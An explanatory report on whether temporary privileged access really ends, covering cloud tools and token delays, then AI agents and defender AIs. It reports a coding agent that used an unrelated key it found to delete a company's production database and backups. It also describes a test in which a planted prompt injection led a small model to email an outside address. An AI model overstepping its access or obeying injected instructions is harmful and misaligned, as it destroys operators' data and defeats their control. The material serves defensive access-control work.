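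The issuing system then records the end of the grant and orders the removal, but the removal may fail. HashiCorp's Vault, a program that issues credentials, can create a database account for the engineer and attach a lease to it. According to HashiCorp's *Lease, renew, and revoke*, Vault automatically revokes the credential when the lease expires. To do so, it has to reach the database. In HashiCorp's tutorial *Troubleshoot irrevocable leases*, the reader switches the database off before the lease expires. Vault tries to revoke the lease six times, then marks it as irrevocable and stops trying. The account is still in the database, so it will work again when the database restarts, unless it has its own end date.

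An administrator can count irrevocable leases with a single command, but a count of zero doesn't prove that every account is gone. Vault also lets an administrator delete a lease by force, which in the tutorial brings the count from one to zero while the database is still off. HashiCorp warns that forced removal can leave Vault "out of sync" with the systems it manages, so the administrator should first check in the database that the account no longer works. Vault's behaviour may also depend on its version. The tutorial describes the irrevocable label as a feature of version 1.8.0 and later, whereas a support article, HashiCorp's *Expiration Manager*, describes Vault deleting the lease record after six failures. In a version that does this, the lease would not appear in the list of irrevocable leases.

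If the engineer's rights come from a directory, the directory has to remove them. Microsoft says that Privileged Identity Management (PIM), its just-in-time tool, removes a role within seconds of the deadline. But a temporary grant of group ownership can turn into standing access, because Entra does not allow anyone to remove a group's last active owner. If the engineer becomes a group's temporary owner and its only permanent owner then leaves the company, Microsoft says PIM will try for up to 30 days to end her ownership and then stop, leaving her as an active owner. A company can avoid this by giving each such group at least two permanent owners and replacing any who leave.

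Administrators can also interfere with a removal by accident. Microsoft notes that some of them can edit groups outside PIM and override its changes. Google Cloud warns that its tool may not work properly if anyone edits the policy entries it created. For example, an administrator tidying up the policy might delete the time condition from the engineer's entry, leaving it with no end date. Google Cloud also warns that Terraform, a program that sets access policies from a configuration file, can override the tool's entries if an administrator sets it up to control the whole policy. According to Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a technical reference, the tool permanently flags any grant whose entries someone has changed from outside. The flag means that the tool "no longer has any certainty" about the user's access. It doesn't show that access remains, since the outside change may have removed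 it early.

### Delays after the permission has gone

Other systems may keep copies of the old permission for a while. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* and the documentation of Microsoft and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, give these delays:

| What has to end | Documented delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Role assigned through PIM | Seconds | Microsoft |
| Permission in a Google Cloud access policy | Typically 2 minutes, potentially 7 or longer | Google Cloud |
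| Membership of a Google group | Typically several minutes, potentially hours or longer | Google Cloud |
| Effect of a group change in services such as Exchange Online | Up to one day | Microsoft |
| Entra access token | 1 hour by default, up to 28 hours in some sessions | Microsoft |
| AWS application session | Up to 30 minutes | AWS |
| AWS account session | Up to 12 hours | AWS |

Google Cloud adds that removing someone from a group is generally slower to take effect than adding them. An administrator who saw the engineer gain her rights within a minute of 09:00 therefore can't assume that she lost them within a minute of 13:00. Microsoft warns that an application may also cache a user's role and continue to give access after PIM has removed it. Signing out and in again may help, depending on the application.

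The 28-hour tokens result from continuous access evaluation, the Microsoft feature that lets some services reject a token before it expires. Microsoft reasons that a token can safely last longer if the service quickly receives notice of any event that should end it. Its list of such events includes disabling the account, changing the password and revoking all of a user's refresh tokens, but not losing a role or leaving a group, which is how a temporary grant normally ends. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), by the security company ERNW, notes this omission but does not test whether services are notified of a lost role before the token expires. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer token lives are not necessarily an improvement.

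When a group change has to take effect immediately, Microsoft advises revoking the user's sessions. A company could do this at 13:00 for its most dangerous grants, though the engineer would have to sign in again to continue her ordinary work. ERNW also confirmed that setting any value for how often users must sign in shortens the lifetime of the 28-hour tokens to the usual 60 to 90 minutes.

AWS sessions can outlast a grant by several hours. If the engineer starts a 12-hour account session at 12:55, it can last until 00:55. AWS's *Understanding authentication sessions in IAM Identity Center* explains that these sessions run independently of the user's sign-in so that long commands don't stop unexpectedly. The administrator sets the maximum length. With a one-hour limit, AWS's stated default for a role's temporary credentials, her session would end by 13:55.

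An administrator can cut off an AWS session early by blocking what its credentials can do. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* says that temporary credentials remain valid until they expire, but that AWS checks their permissions at each use. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a rule that denies every action to anyone who took on the role before a chosen moment. The rule applies to everyone using that role, so a colleague halfway through another repair may lose unsaved work. If the engineer signed in through AWS's central login service, AWS's *Revoke active IAM role sessions created by permission sets* says the company must have prepared the blocking rule in advance, so a company that first looks for this procedure after a theft will lose time setting it up.

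Access to an open document can last longer than the session rules suggest. Microsoft notes that when several people edit a document together, someone who should have lost access may keep it until they close the document or the Office application.

### What independent tests have measured

The delays in the table are the makers' own statements about how their products normally behave. The irrevocable leases and the group owner who can't be removed are known ways for removal to fail. Neither gives the share of grants that stay open after they should have ended, and there appears to be no independently measured rate for any of these products.

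ERNW's tests come closest to checking whether access ends when a grant expires. The company measured how quickly four Microsoft services rejected a token after each of eight events, such as an administrator revoking the user's tokens. It sent a request every 10 seconds until the service rejected one, and ran each test three times. SharePoint Online and Teams usually rejected the token within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange Online often took up to five minutes, even after a password reset. Microsoft Graph, which programs use to reach many Microsoft services, took from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. Changes to a user's network location took effect immediately in every test.

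These results mostly fit Microsoft's statement that delays may reach 15 minutes. But three runs are too few to rule out a failure that happens once in a hundred times, and ERNW calls its timings only a rough guide. And the tests covered deliberate acts, such as disabling an account, whereas the engineer's grant ends when a role expires.

The larger problem ERNW found is that few services can reject a token early. It obtained tokens for 780 of Microsoft's own services and could read 740 of them. Only 33 of those 740, or 4.5 percent, showed support for continuous access evaluation. Azure Resource Manager, which administrators use to manage servers in Microsoft's cloud, showed none, so an engineer repairing a server there may hold a token that lasts its full hour or more. The 4.5 percent counts an obscure service the same as Exchange Online, and the four services that Microsoft names as supporting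 the feature are among its most widely used. Even a service that supports the feature can reject a token early only if the program requested that kind of token, and ERNW saw Microsoft's own programs regularly request ordinary ones instead.

### Disabling accounts after a period without use

Many organisations have a rule that disables any account nobody has used for a set period, often 90 days. ICE's 45-day script was one such rule. Such rules act as a safety net when every earlier step has failed, because they don't depend on anyone knowing the access should have ended.

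A rule based on account inactivity takes effect long after a grant of a few hours should have ended. It may never apply to an engineer whose leftover administrator rights are attached to her ordinary account, because she signs in to that account every day. A rule based on when she last used each permission would catch those rights, provided she had stopped using them.

An inactivity rule also can't close a leftover account that someone is still misusing. CIO Dive describes a dispute between the software company Epic Systems and Tata Consultancy Services. A Tata employee reportedly used a login from an earlier contract to enter Epic's web portal for more than two years, and shared it with colleagues. Between June 2012 and June 2014, people used the login to download more than 6,000 documents. If someone signed in at least once every 90 days, the account would always have looked active.

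Some organisations have the rule but don't follow it. CIO Dive also reports that a mid-2010s audit of the US State Department found 2,601 accounts that the department should have disabled under its policy after 90 days without use. Almost 2,000 of them had been unused for more than a year, so they were at least nine months overdue. The auditors criticised the lack of a central, automated process. The department contested the report, saying it continued to "routinely delete stale accounts". Both the audit's finding and the department's claim could be true if staff regularly deleted some accounts but missed others. The count is reported without a total, so we can't tell what share of the department's accounts broke the rule.

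Automated tools can still fail on some accounts. *Status of Recommendations* (Virkar, 2026) follows up an audit that advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US nuclear safety regulator, to make sure it disabled accounts after 90 days without use. The NRC replied on 22 December 2025 that its automated tools worked as intended except when staff reopened a recent leaver's account to preserve its contents. The agency planned to fix this by the end of March 2026. In January 2026, the inspector general's office left the recommendation open until it could confirm the fix.

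Reopening a leaver's account to copy files is itself a temporary grant. It has a clear purpose and should take a few days at most. If staff had to enter an end date whenever they reopened an account, a timer could close it again without waiting for the inactivity rule.

### How to check that a grant has ended

The check begins at 08:59, before the grant starts, when someone, or preferably a program, records the engineer's roles, her groups, the groups that contain those groups, and any roles she is eligible to activate. The record should also list the accounts, keys and security rules on the server she will repair.

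After 13:00 the checker first looks at the issuing system. On Google Cloud, each grant has separate fields for when access began and when the system removed it. According to Google Cloud's *google.cloud.privilegedaccessmanager v1.types.Grant.AuditTrail*, an empty removal time means the system has not removed the access yet. A program can therefore search for grants that are past their planned end and still have no removal time. It should also search for the flag that marks outside changes. In Vault, the equivalent is the list of irrevocable leases. HashiCorp's *How to list and revoke Vault irrevocable leases by Vault lease id* shows that the list includes the reason for each failure, such as a database that Vault couldn't reach.

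If an administrator ended the grant early, the checker should confirm that the revocation finished. Google Cloud's *Revoke grants in Privileged Access Manager* gives an example in which the initial response to a revocation request shows that the operation is not yet done. The administrator then has to check its status again. A script that treats the first response as success would record the access as closed too soon.

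Next, the checker compares the engineer's current access with the record from 08:59. Any difference needs an explanation, though it may be legitimate. For example, she may have joined a new project at 11:00 and received rights for it through a separate approval. The checker also has to compare her eligible roles, because an administrator may have extended her eligibility during the repair.

The checker then tests whether the server refuses an action that the engineer could perform only as an administrator. The action should be harmless if it succeeds, such as viewing a protected setting. The engineer should also perform it during the grant, because a refusal at 13:10 means little if the action never worked. At 13:10 she should also try an action that doesn't need administrator rights. If that fails too, the network may be down, and the refusal doesn't show that her administrator rights have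 ended.

As in the Linux case, the test needs both a new login and a session that was open before the deadline. If the old session still works at 13:10, the checker can compare the time with the documented delays. If the session should last no more than an hour, the checker repeats the test shortly after its latest possible end. If access still works then, a known delay no longer explains it, and the access has failed to end as it should. On a system where an extra hour could do serious harm, the administrator should end the session immediately and investigate the cause afterwards.

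A refusal also shows only that access has ended on one system. Google Cloud warns that a recent change may not yet apply everywhere, so the checker should test each important system on which the engineer used her rights. She should not have to share her password for the test, since she can run it herself while a colleague watches the server's log.

The checker also needs a list of everything created or changed between 09:00 and 13:00, including accounts, keys, permissions and scheduled jobs. When Vault revokes a token, it also revokes every lease created with that token, but it can't do the same for an account that the engineer created by hand inside the database. Each item on the list needs an owner who either removes it or approves it as a separate grant. The account for the backup program may be worth keeping, but its owner should decide whether it still needs administrator rights.

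The result for each grant is "closed", "open" or "unknown". A grant is unknown if the server did not respond, the log for those hours is missing, or nobody made a record at 08:59. Unknown grants should stay on the list until someone finds out whether they closed. Suppose a company checks 200 grants and finds 190 closed, 1 open and 9 unknown. If it leaves out the unknown grants, it can report that 99.5 percent ended properly (190 / 191). But if all nine are still open, the true figure is 95 percent (190 / 200).

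Checks have to run before the records are deleted. Google Cloud's just-in-time tool deletes the record of a grant 30 days after the grant ends, although separate audit logs last longer. A team that checks once a quarter and relies only on the tool would find no record of about two thirds of the grants that ended since its last check.

### How many leftover rights are open at once

Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, gives the average number of leftover rights that are open at any time:

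L = r × W

Here r is the number of grants per day that fail to end, and W is the average number of days each one stays open. Suppose a company issues 20 grants a day and 99.5 percent of them end properly. These figures are illustrative and don't come from any measured product. The company then leaves 20 × 0.005 = 0.1 grants open per day, or about one every 10 days.

If every check finds and closes all leftover rights, W is half the time between checks:

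| Time between checks | Average days open (W) | Average number open (L) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 | 4.5 |
| 7 days | 3.5 | 0.35 |
| 1 day | 0.5 | 0.05 |

With quarterly checks, the number of leftover rights rises from zero just after a check to about nine just before the next. With daily checks, there are usually none, and there is one about 5 percent of the time. Daily checks therefore reduce the average number 90-fold without making the company's expiry software any more reliable. To achieve the same with quarterly checks, the company would have to cut its failures from one grant in 200 to one in 18,000.

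Frequent checks help only if someone acts on the results. If an administrator takes two days to close each leftover after the daily check finds it, W rises from 0.5 to 2.5 days and the average number open rises to 0.25. Most of the exposure would come from the wait for the administrator, so checking every hour would make little difference.

The checks also have to cover new accounts and keys. Suppose one leftover right in ten is an account that the engineer created by hand, and the daily check examines only her own permissions. The company would then accumulate about 3.7 unnoticed accounts a year (0.01 × 365). After a year, they would outnumber the leftover rights that the check can detect by about 80 to one. A monthly check that includes new accounts and keys would be more useful than running the daily check more often.

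Little's law also applies to the documented delays. If each of the 20 daily grants leaves a token that works for an extra hour, an average of 0.83 grants are open past their deadline at any time (20 × 1/24). If each leaves an AWS session that lasts another 12 hours, the average is 10, more than twice the number left by failed removals under quarterly checks. An extra hour with an honest engineer is less worrying than forgotten access that lasts for weeks, but a company with 12-hour sessions could reduce its total exposure more by shortening them than by fixing the rare failed removals.

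A company has to measure its own reversion rate before it can rely on a figure such as 99.5 percent. If failures are unrelated to each other, it would need to check about 600 grants and find no failures to be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 200 fail. At 20 grants a day, that takes 30 days. If it finds three failures in 600, which matches the assumed rate, the true failure rate could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 1.5 percent. With quarterly checks, that would mean an average of 1 to 13 leftover rights open at a time.

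## Ending the access of an AI agent

When an engineer's administrator rights end at 13:00, a colleague can ask her what she set up during the repair. An AI agent doing the same repair may have divided the work among other agents, scheduled jobs for the evening and changed its plan several times since the manager approved the grant. If the company stops the agent's program at 13:00, the other agents could still be making changes under the same grant at 14:00.

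### Why an agent's access is harder to end

Unlike an employee, an AI agent has no last day in the personnel records. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, lists events that should lead a company to revoke an agent's access: the agent finishes its task, loses a tool, receives a new model or new instructions, leaks a credential or starts making unusual requests. Several of these could happen in one afternoon without the personnel office being told.

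An agent may also keep running after the employee responsible for it leaves. Delinea (2026), which sells software for controlling privileged access, published a survey of 1,000 finance leaders, 879 of whom used AI in critical business applications. Delinea reports that "a sizable share" had agents that kept operating after the person who deployed them had left. Without a percentage, we can't compare this finding with the audits of leavers' accounts.

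Many AI agents run on someone else's access. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) describes a survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Respondents could name more than one arrangement. Of these respondents, 43 percent said their organisations used shared service accounts for agents, 36 percent said they gave agents their own identities, and 31 percent said they let agents work under a human user's identity. An agent that runs under an engineer's identity may have every access right she has collected over the years. The company can't disable that account without locking her out too, and the logs may show her name for both her actions and the agent's. Giving the agent its own identity avoids both problems.

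An agent's powers can also grow without anyone changing its program. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent that is approved to read a calendar and later gains tools for email or payments. They recommend a new approval whenever someone adds a tool, since the original approval covered only the calendar.

Passing work to other agents makes it harder to tell when a grant has served its purpose. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent with permission to buy one item. It asks two other agents to help and allows each to buy one. The grant should end with the first purchase, but the other agent can still buy a second item without exceeding its own limit. A shared record can prevent this if agents must use it to reserve the single permitted purchase before buying.

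An AI agent's purchase request may time out without a reply. Revoking the grant would prevent a second attempt but would not reveal whether the shop had completed the first, so someone has to ask the shop.

### Counting permissions an agent no longer needs

Checking each action separately doesn't show how much unneeded access an agent still has. Suppose an agent reads a settings file, changes a server's configuration and sends a status message. A system could correctly approve all three actions without recording that the agent could still change the configuration while sending the message.

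Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, propose a way to count this leftover access. At each step, they compare the permissions the agent could use with those it needs for that step. Capability-step exposure is the total number of unneeded permissions, added up over all the steps:

exposure = sum over steps t of |A(t) \ N(t)|

Here A(t) is the set of permissions available at step t, N(t) is the set needed at that step, and the backslash means "in the first set but not the second". One unneeded permission available for one step counts as one unit. Stale-after-use exposure, a direct measure of privilege creep, is the part of this total that comes from permissions the agent needed earlier and will not need again.

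The three-step task needs one permission per step: read, configure and send. A task-long grant provides all three from the start, so two are unneeded at every step. An accumulating grant adds each permission when the agent first needs it but removes none. A step lease provides only the permission for the current step and ends it when the step ends.

| Grant | Unneeded while reading | Unneeded while configuring | Unneeded while sending | Total exposure | Stale part |
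|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-long | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Accumulating | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Step lease | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The stale part is the same for the task-long and accumulating grants. In both, the agent can still read the file during the second step, and can still read and configure during the third. The accumulating grant has a lower total only because the agent doesn't get permissions before it needs them.

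Yu and colleagues then replayed 12 fixed workflows, covering storage, communication and cloud operations, under these three kinds of grant and under full access to the relevant area. The figures are averages per workflow.

| Grant | Total exposure | Stale part | Permissions left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 117.33 | 13 | 22.33 |
| Task-long | 26 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Accumulating | 13 | 13 | 5.5 |
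| Step lease | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving from task-long to accumulating grants would halve total exposure but leave the stale part at 13, so an administrator who looked only at the total might wrongly conclude that stale access had halved too. Choosing permissions more carefully removes those the task never needs, and granting them later removes early access, but the company has to use expiry or revocation to remove stale access.

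The replay's results follow from the length of the workflows, so they are little evidence of how agents behave. Each step in a workflow needs one new permission. An agent that keeps all its permissions therefore has none stale at the first step, one at the second and so on, for a total of n(n − 1)/2 units over n steps. The workflows have 4, 5, 6 or 7 steps, which give 6, 10, 15 and 21 units, an average of 13. A 50-step workflow would give 1,225 units, so leftover access could build up quickly during long tasks if each step needed a new permission.

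The zero for step leases also holds by construction. The software looked up the permission each step needed in an oracle, a source of correct answers that a real system would not have. The researchers supplied those answers, which they knew because they had written the workflows. Yu and colleagues call the step lease an upper bound on what expiry can achieve, not a deployable design.

A real agent often chooses its next step after seeing the result of the previous one, so nobody can be sure that it has used a permission for the last time. If a configuration change fails, for example, the agent may need to read the settings file again. None of the 12 workflows needed the same permission twice or included a retry. In real use, a step lease would sometimes end a permission too early, and the agent would have to request it again.

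The measure is still useful once a task is over. A company can go through the logs, assume each permission was needed until its last recorded use, and count how long it stayed available afterwards. Hours are a better unit than steps here, since one step may take a second and the next a whole night. Yu and colleagues define a version that multiplies the time each unneeded permission was available by a weight for how dangerous that permission is.

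### A test with a small model

Yu and colleagues also tested whether stale access could lead to a harmful action. They gave Qwen2 7B, a small language model, a simulated mail task in which it had to read a message, draft a reply, send it to an approved recipient and archive the original. In half the runs, a false delivery receipt arrived after the approved reply had gone out. The receipt contained a prompt injection, an instruction planted in material that an agent reads, to send a second message to an outside address.

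The model tried to send the second message in all 12 of these runs. The message went out in all nine runs with full, task-long or accumulating access, and in none of the three with step leases. The model completed its real task every time. The step leases blocked the message because they had already removed the permission to send, not because they made the model any better at recognising the trick.

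The results of nine out of nine and none out of three are less conclusive than they sound, because the three runs with each kind of grant differed only in their random seed and produced the same sequence of actions. The test also covered only one model, one task and one injected instruction. The timing favoured the lease, because the false receipt arrived after the agent had finished sending. If the instruction had arrived in the original message, the agent would still have needed permission to send its reply. A lease that allowed the agent to send any message at that step might have let it write to the outside address. To prevent that, the lease would also have to specify the recipient.

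### Work that continues after the agent has stopped

Removing an agent's permissions doesn't necessarily stop work that another system has already accepted. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which the usual signs that access has ended are present, but the work can still go ahead. Suppose a company approves a project, and an agent working on it reserves ten cloud servers. The agent then puts a message in a queue telling a remote worker program to start them. The company cancels the project and receives an acknowledgement. It revokes the agent's token and confirms that the agent's process has ended. But the queue accepted the message before the cancellation, so the worker can still pick it up and start the servers.

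All three observations were correct, but none of them covered the queue:

| What the company observes | What it establishes | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A service acknowledges the cancellation | The service accepted the request or tried to act on it | Work already under way may finish |
| The agent's token no longer works | The issuer has revoked that token | Other credentials derived from it, and work already accepted, may continue |
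| The agent's process has ended | One program has stopped | Remote tasks, queued messages and scheduled jobs may run |

Deleting the worker would stop legitimate work on project B, which also uses it and has its own valid approval. If the company simply relabelled A's job as part of B, the job would continue under an approval that was never meant to cover it. Zhu and Wang allow a job to continue only if B's approval is sufficient by itself for exactly the same remaining work. The system must also make a new authorisation decision and record the switch.

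### A cut, barriers and an account of work in transit

Zhu and Wang's remedy starts with a cut at the root grant, the original approval from which the agent's other permissions derive. The company permanently records that this grant has ended, after which nobody can use it to issue or extend permissions. The cut doesn't affect work that other systems have already accepted, so it alone would not have stopped the worker in the counterexample.

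Every system that can accept an action under the grant needs a barrier that rejects any new action relying on that grant, even if the agent scheduled it earlier. The revocation may not reach every system at once. If the company revokes the grant at 13:00 and the cloud service sets its barrier at 13:02, the service may still accept a request at 13:01. The service has to give a receipt for each request it accepts during this gap and confirm that the request can't lead to further actions.

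The company also has to account for messages travelling between systems. A message can leave one system just before that system checks for unfinished work, and reach the next system just after its check. Both systems would then correctly report no unfinished work, and the message would be missed. To prevent this, the company gives each message a unique identifier and matches every message sent under the old grant to a single outcome: another system accepted it, a barrier rejected it, or it expired at an enforced deadline. Counting messages sent and received is not enough, because a lost message and a duplicate could cancel out.

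The result is "quiescent" if the old grant can't lead to any new action, "not quiescent" if the company finds something still open, and "indeterminate" if evidence is missing. These correspond closely to "closed", "open" and "unknown" in the checks on the engineer's grant. A timeout can't turn an indeterminate result into a quiescent one. Zhu and Wang show that if the agent could have used a service that neither lists its unfinished work nor offers a barrier, the remaining evidence can't always settle whether access has ended. When it can't, "indeterminate" is the correct result.

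A quiescent result covers only new actions. It does not undo changes that a system accepted before its barrier, or retrieve data the agent has already sent.

### What the 17 tests established

Zhu and Wang built a working version of the protocol and ran 17 test cases. In the main comparison, a worker program scheduled an action before the controller intervened, then tried to carry it out after acknowledging a cancellation.

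| Intervention | Cases | What happened to the late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cut without a barrier | 1 | Accepted |
| Cut and barrier | 2 | Rejected in both |
| Cut and barrier, then a restart | 1 | Rejected |
| Cut and barrier, with a program that had loaded the old records | 1 | Rejected |

The other ten cases covered situations such as missing evidence, messages in transit and moving a job to another valid approval. All 17 cases ended as Zhu and Wang had specified in advance. A separately written checking program agreed with every result and rejected all 44 records that they had altered to break the protocol's rules.

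The tests show that the barrier, not the cancellation or the cut, stopped the late action in this program. They don't show how often revocation fails in deployed systems. The experiment used no outside services, and its "actions" were harmless entries in a local record. Some components stood in for cloud services or queues, but no real service had to list its work or enforce a barrier. The score of 17 out of 17 therefore measures whether the program follows its own rules.

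The formal guarantee also depends on the company having a complete list of the systems through which the agent could act. A scheduler missing from the list could start a job after the protocol had marked the grant closed. Companies that let agents choose their own tools may find it hard to keep the list complete.

A company can still use parts of the method with ordinary software. It can give every queued job an end time no later than the grant's and have the program that runs the job check that time before acting. The AWS rule for cutting off a role's existing sessions can act as a barrier, but it won't stop a job that the agent set up to run under a different role. Before issuing the grant, the administrator should list the systems where the agent may create such jobs and find out how to block them in each.

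### How companies end agents' access now

The most common methods of ending an agent's access in the Cloud Security Alliance survey resemble those that fail in the counterexample. According to ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents*, 49 percent of organisations disabled the agent's identity or revoked its tokens, and 42 percent shut down the computing environment it ran in. Only 33 percent removed or changed access policies in real time. Changing policies comes closer to a barrier if the system checks the policy before each action. ITPro also reports that 68 percent couldn't clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's, which would make it hard to list everything an agent had left behind. Aembit, a company that sells access controls for software, commissioned the survey.

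Many organisations don't automatically end an AI agent's access. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports a 2026 survey by Delinea in which 42 percent of IT and security leaders had no automatic way to remove AI access when a session ended. Some organisations revoked permissions on a schedule, some left credentials active until an audit, and others relied on employees to disconnect the tools.

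Delinea (2026) surveyed 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 other employees in eight countries. All worked at organisations that used AI and had at least 500 employees, so the results may not apply to smaller firms. Delinea also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells software that limits how long agents have access.

The 42 percent is the share of organisations without an automatic method for removing an agent's access, and it doesn't measure how much access agents kept. An employee at one of those organisations may have disconnected every tool by hand. The other 58 percent may have automatic removal for only some of their tools, and the survey did not test whether it worked. Help Net Security notes that some organisations can revoke an agent's credentials immediately but need more time to end its session. The figure is still good evidence that many large companies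 lack a basic safeguard.

An earlier Delinea survey supports the same conclusion. In March 2026, Delinea (2026) reported that 59 percent of organisations lacked a workable alternative to standing privileged access for software identities and AI agents. The March result is not independent confirmation, because both surveys come from the same seller and rely on respondents' accounts of their own organisations.

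Stopping an agent quickly is also difficult. In Delinea's September survey, 55 percent of organisations took at least a day to detect an agent that had gone beyond its permitted scope. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, a survey by another identity-software vendor, found that 26 percent of companies could revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes.

Even a grant that lasts only minutes may be too long for an AI agent. Clubic's *Qui a donné à l’IA l’accès aux données sensibles ?* describes an incident at a company called PocketOS in April 2026. A coding agent in a test environment had trouble with its credentials, found a key unrelated to its task, and used it to delete the company's production database and backups in nine seconds. Ending the agent's own grant on time would not have disabled that key, so anyone preparing a temporary grant for an agent should also look for working credentials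 in the files and systems the agent can read.

### The cost of asking for approval too often

Without an oracle, a company might try to imitate step leases by having a person approve every step. If an agent takes 120 steps to repair a server and each approval takes one minute, the approver spends two hours on one repair. The agent has to wait whenever the approver is away. After fifty harmless requests, the approver may well stop reading new ones before approving them.

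Employees may also avoid the approval process. In Delinea's September survey, 76 percent of employees said they had at some point bypassed the required approval for using AI. Clubic adds that 48 percent always or regularly used AI to access company data without formal approval. These figures don't show that frequent requests were the cause. Help Net Security mentions deadlines and business demands, and some employees didn't know which steps to follow. Access obtained without approval may have no recorded purpose or end date, so an auditor who finds it later can't tell when it should have ended. Surapani and colleagues warn that burdensome rules drive people to create agents in secret. They recommend making it easier to register an agent and get narrow permissions than to go around the rules.

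A company can frequently end an agent's permissions without asking a person for approval each time. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping related actions into one clearly limited request and reusing the approval while its conditions still hold. A manager could approve an agent to read the mail server's settings, restart the mail service and report to the help desk, all before 13:00. Software could then grant permission to restart the service just before the agent needs it and remove it afterwards. The manager would be asked again only if the agent wanted to do something else, such as change a second server, so the repair might involve 120 short leases but only two human decisions.

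This works best when the manager can describe the task precisely. An approval to "do whatever is needed to fix the mail" gives the software little basis for choosing the agent's permissions. If the cause of the problem is still unknown, Zhou and Zhang propose approving a limited investigation first. The agent could read the server's logs and settings for half an hour, then request the permissions for a specific repair. This adds one approval, but the manager can compare the second request with what the agent found.

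The company should also check that the approver still reads the requests. A manager who has approved 100 in a row may have received only reasonable requests, or may be approving them automatically. An occasional harmless test request that the manager ought to refuse, such as one for access to payroll files during a mail repair, would help show which is true.

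## Judging whether a defender AI's temporary powers would end

A manager can approve a short, precise list of actions for an agent repairing a mail server, but often can't do this during an attack because nobody knows yet which machines the intruder has reached. One proposal is to keep a defender AI under tight limits and loosen them only during an attack. In normal times, the AI reads logs, raises alerts and suggests actions for people to carry out. When staff confirm an attack, the AI may act by itself, and its old limits return once the attack ends.

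The proposal can involve two kinds of limit on the AI. The company decides what the AI may do on its systems, such as whether it can disconnect a laptop. The AI's developer builds safeguards into the model that block some security work because an attacker could ask for the same help. If an emergency loosens both limits, each has to be restored separately, and the company may depend on the developer to restore the safeguards.

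### The argument over looser limits

*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the basic complaint that a defensive AI must obey laws that a hostile one can ignore. Cisco Talos, the research arm of a company that sells security products, makes a more practical version of the argument in *The safety penalty*. Attackers can run openly available models with few restrictions, so a defensive model that refuses a task during a crisis gives them the advantage. CEPA, a policy institute, argues that governments should assume sophisticated attackers will get capable models regardless of the rules, and should avoid delaying defenders' access to such models.

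SANS, which trains security staff, proposes narrow, auditable legal exceptions for defensive AI, along with supervised trials in which security teams log everything. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, published an argument that developers can't just take a user's word that they are authorised, but that safeguards which ignore context hold back organisations that follow the rules.

There is also a good reason to keep the limits. The blog post *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first* points out that mistakes hurt defenders more than attackers. In one attack campaign, the model sometimes invented credentials, which did the attackers little harm. An invented detail in a defender's incident report sends responders to the wrong place. If the defender AI can also act on its own mistake, it might cut off a healthy payroll server before anyone reads the report.

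These arguments are compatible because a refusal does most harm during a crisis, while a mistaken action can do harm at any time. Temporarily loosening restrictions is attractive because it accepts the risk of mistakes only when speed matters most, but that advantage disappears if the restrictions aren't restored. The case for giving defenders more freedom doesn't establish how long they would keep it, so that has to be judged from how such a grant would work and from related evidence about people, software and the developers' own access programmes.

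### Six hours of wider powers

Suppose a company confirms an intrusion at 02:00. The on-call security manager activates a role that lets the company's defender AI cut machines off from the network and reset credentials across the company. The role ends at 08:00. By then, the AI has cut off 40 machines and reset 300 employees' passwords.

The role expires at 08:00, and the AI's new requests start to fail once any tokens it still holds run out. Several other things are still unfinished.

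The 40 machines are still cut off, because ending the power to isolate a machine doesn't reconnect it. Some of them may still contain the intruder's software, so they should stay cut off until someone has examined them. But if the AI's role is the only quick way to reconnect machines, the company will have to renew it just to undo what the AI did. The manager can prevent this by making sure, before the role ends, that the help desk can reconnect machines.

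Another six laptops were switched off overnight, and the AI's orders to isolate them are still queued. When employees turn the laptops on at 08:45, those orders could take effect after the grant has ended, like the queued message in Zhu and Wang's example. Deleting the orders might leave infected laptops on the network. The manager should receive the list of queued orders at 08:00 and reissue under her own authority the ones she agrees with.

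The passwords are a bigger problem, because if the AI chose the 300 new passwords, it may still be able to sign in as those employees after its role ends. It is safer to have each employee choose a new password through a link that the AI never sees. For accounts used by programs, a separate password store can generate the new credential and deliver it directly to the program.

At 07:45 the manager must decide whether to renew the role. She has seen no sign of the intruder for three hours. The intruder may have left or may be waiting. She renews the role until 14:00. At that point she has no better information, and she renews it again. If this continues for a week, she will have approved 28 renewals of a six-hour grant.

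### Why the manager might keep renewing

An attack rarely has an agreed end. Large companies face attempted break-ins all the time, so a grant that lasts "while we are under attack" may never have to end. Even after a confirmed intrusion, a lack of new evidence doesn't prove that the intruder has gone.

The manager also has more to lose from ending the powers too early than from keeping them too long. A simple calculation, with invented figures, shows how much this could matter. Suppose the company would lose $2 million if the intruder came back while the AI lacked its powers. Six more hours of those powers have an expected cost of $1,000, mainly from mistaken isolations and possible misuse. If p is the chance that the intruder is still there and will act during the next six hours, renewing is worthwhile when

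p × 2,000,000 > 1,000

which means whenever p is above 0.05 percent. Suppose p is 50 percent at 08:00 and halves with every quiet six hours. The manager then renews ten times, and the powers end 66 hours after they began.

| How the manager sees the decision | Renews while p is above | End if p keeps halving | End if p never falls below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| She counts all the costs to the company | 0.05% | Hour 66 | Never |
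| She counts only a tenth of the cost of keeping the powers | 0.005% | Hour 90 | Never |
| The company can restore the powers in five minutes | 5% | Hour 30 | Hour 30 |

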